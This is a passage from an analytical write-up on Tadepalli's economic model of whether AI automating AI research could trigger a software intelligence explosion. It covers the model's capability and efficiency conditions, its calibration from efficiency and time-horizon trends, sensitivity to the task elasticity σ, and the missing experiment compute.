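His range for σ, from 0 to 0.83, also combines different elasticities. At the lower end, tasks can't replace each other at all. He supports this with the lower of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, which is of the elasticity between research labor and near-frontier experiments. The upper end comes from GATE, which limits ρ to at most −0.2 so that tasks are always complements. That limit excludes the top of the range GATE cites, a σ of 0.87, which corresponds to a ρ of −0.15.

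Tadepalli acknowledges that Whitfill and Wu's estimates are only indirect evidence about his σ. The capital–labor estimates are probably too high for his purpose because they include some automation of new tasks, which his model counts separately.

### Capability and efficiency

The standard formula for research counts only the total quantity of research effort. Tadepalli objects that, by this formula, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The formula also implies that many weak AI researchers would be as good as a few strong ones.

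He therefore separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability, written α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. If a model starts writing better code with the same compute, that counts as efficiency, because AI could already do the task. Capability rises only when AI can do a task that previously required a person.

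Research output in his model follows a CES formula until α reaches a threshold of X/(L + X), where X is AI labor and L is human labor. Above the threshold, output is L + X. This is Proposition 1 of his paper.

Suppose AI supplies nine times as much labor as the human staff, so the threshold is 90 percent. With a σ of 0.61, research output is 4.2 times what people could produce alone if AI can do half the tasks, and 10 times if it can do 90 percent. Making AI capable of the last 10 percent adds nothing, because the company would be spreading the same AI labor over more tasks and would do just as well to leave some of them to people. Only greater efficiency, which increases X, can raise output further.

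Korinek and Suh's model has the same threshold, with capital in place of AI labor. Once automation passes the threshold, people and machines become perfect substitutes at the margin, and wages fall to the return on capital.

### The two conditions for an explosion

To find out whether progress keeps accelerating, Tadepalli assumes that both kinds of progress depend on the level of AI technology, A. A 1 percent increase in A raises efficiency by η percent and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. The number of human researchers and the stock of compute stay fixed.

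AI labor then grows in proportion to A^η. The ceiling set by the human tasks grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1 − σ)), because it depends on the human share raised to the power −1/(1 − σ). In the long run, research output grows only as fast as the slower of the two. With the law of motion introduced earlier, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1 − σ)β (capability)

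λ is again how well research scales when more of it happens at once, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing each condition by its right-hand side gives two returns, both of which must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the number of times AI labor doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the corresponding number for the ceiling.

If only the efficiency condition holds, AI labor becomes abundant, but the remaining human tasks hold research back. If only the capability condition holds, AI can do more and more tasks, but the supply of AI labor grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

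AI research never becomes fully automated in this model, but an explosion is still possible if the human share shrinks fast enough. Davidson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about automation when tasks are complements. The task elasticity, σ, appears only in the capability condition, so no value of σ makes an explosion possible if efficiency improves too slowly.

### The calibration

Tadepalli estimates the two returns from recent trends in AI.

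| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI efficiency | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Growth in research staff | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9 to 3.2 |
| Growth in time horizon | 6.9-fold a year | 4.8 to 10.6 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 46% | 31% to 71% |
| Task-length index, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Task elasticity, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. In continuous rates (the logarithms of the multiples in the table), this is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Half the weight in the efficiency estimate goes to a study of how fast the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen, after allowing for better hardware. The rest goes to three estimates based on training. One of those is only 0.09, about a tenth of the baseline, because it counts only improvements that work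 equally well at any scale.

Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. He also assumes that work time across long tasks follows a Pareto distribution with index k. With a k of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do.

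The human share of tasks then shrinks at a continuous rate of 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or 1.16, which means it falls by 69 percent a year from software progress alone. The capability return is:

1.16 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The 0.39 is 1 − σ. The rate of automation is remarkably fast. Jones and Tonetti estimated that even the computer industry automated only 4.2 percent of its remaining human tasks a year. AI research in the 2020s may well be different, but METR's tasks have clearer goals than most real research, and software can score them. The estimate of k also rests on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours.

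To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew random values for all six inputs 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Only the capability condition held in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on distributions he chose to cover the published evidence.

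### How much the borrowed value matters

At Tadepalli's baseline, replacing 0.61 with any other value in his range leaves the capability return above 1. The table shows the returns for several values of σ. The last column gives the approximate share of draws that would produce an explosion if σ were fixed at that value and the other inputs varied.

| σ | Capability return | Efficiency return | Draws with an explosion |
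|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.07 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.07 | 54% |
| 0.61 | 3.45 | 1.07 | 56% |
| 0.83 | 7.9 | 1.07 | 56% |

The lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates, and at baseline the efficiency return is lower in every row. So the baseline result would have been the same if Tadepalli had used Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 or assumed no substitution.

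He also calculates how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear if we learned the exact value of each input. The figure is 2 percent for σ and 45 percent for the growth of efficiency. The last column shows that σ could still matter somewhat, since the share of draws with an explosion would fall from 49 to about 35 percent if σ were 0. A σ above 0.61 would make almost no difference, because efficiency would already be the obstacle in nearly all the draws without an explosion.

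If automation is slower than the baseline assumes, it matters much more whether the value of σ borrowed from estimates for capital and labor applies to research tasks. With a k of 0.52, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, the capability return is 1.4 if σ is 0.61 but only 0.54 if σ is 0, and the condition holds only if σ exceeds about 0.46.

### The missing experiment compute

Tadepalli's model includes inference compute but not experiment compute, which he says could be one of the biggest bottlenecks to an explosion. The 49 percent therefore includes draws in which a shortage of chips for experiments might prevent an explosion.

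His calibration partly accounts for this. The upper end of his range for growth in research staff, 3.2-fold a year, counts experiment compute as a research input with a weight of about two thirds. Using that figure lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80, because the same efficiency gains then took more research input.

But this corrects only the estimate of past returns. In a software intelligence explosion, experiment compute would also stop growing. If the elasticity between labor and compute is 1 and compute has a weight of two thirds, the return would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate, unless better software reduced the compute needed for each experiment. An error about experiment compute could therefore change Tadepalli's result much more than an error about the task elasticity.

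Forethought's simulations of a software intelligence explosion include experiment compute. They set the elasticity between labor and compute to 1, an assumption Forethought calls important. Their results are more optimistic than this calculation. The median return is 1.2 after allowing for the compute bottleneck, partly because Forethought adjusts it upward to account for AI researchers becoming smarter.

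### What AI companies measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that AI speeds up their research. But AI companies publish different statistics, and Tadepalli says it is unclear which matter most for forecasting an explosion. He notes that Anthropic has divided its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI has automated it. Anthropic published only overall shares, so he couldn't use the catalogue to estimate capability. With the full ratings for several dates, he could have measured, without relying on time horizons, how fast the human share of tasks was shrinking.

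Such ratings could change the estimate of capability. Tadepalli's baseline implies that the human share of research tasks falls by 92 percent a year when compute is also growing. If the ratings showed it falling by only 40 percent a year, and software's share of the progress stayed the same, the capability return would be about 0.70 with a σ of 0.61. That would be too low for an explosion, which would require a σ above about 0.73.

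Success rates for AI agents on research tasks would be a rougher guide, because staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, and a failure rate on tasks of one length doesn't measure the share of all research that needs people.

σ depends on how much research benefits when AI does far more of one task and people do no more of the others, which neither ratings nor success rates measure. A success rate shows only whether AI can do the task. Suppose two companies have each automated half of their research tasks and have unlimited AI labor. If σ is 0 at one and 0.61 at the other, research output doubles at the first and rises 5.9-fold at the second, even though a list of automated tasks would look the same at both.

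Measuring how much more work people produce with AI may not help either. METR's online calculator, *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, considers researchers who produce eight times as much code as before. Suppose they originally spent half their time coding and now divide their time as productively as possible:

| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Overall gain in research |
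|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9-fold |

The overall gain is almost the same in all three cases. If coding and other work are complements, researchers move most of their time to other work, so coding must have become much faster for them to produce eight times as much code. But the extra code is also worth less, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

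The speed-up per hour and the share of time spent coding differ greatly between the three cases, so measuring both would give an estimate of σ. Anthropic records how its staff divide their time among tasks. If it published those figures for several dates, along with how much AI had sped up each task, economists could estimate a task elasticity for AI research directly. They would still have to separate changes in how people divide their time from changes in which tasks need people.
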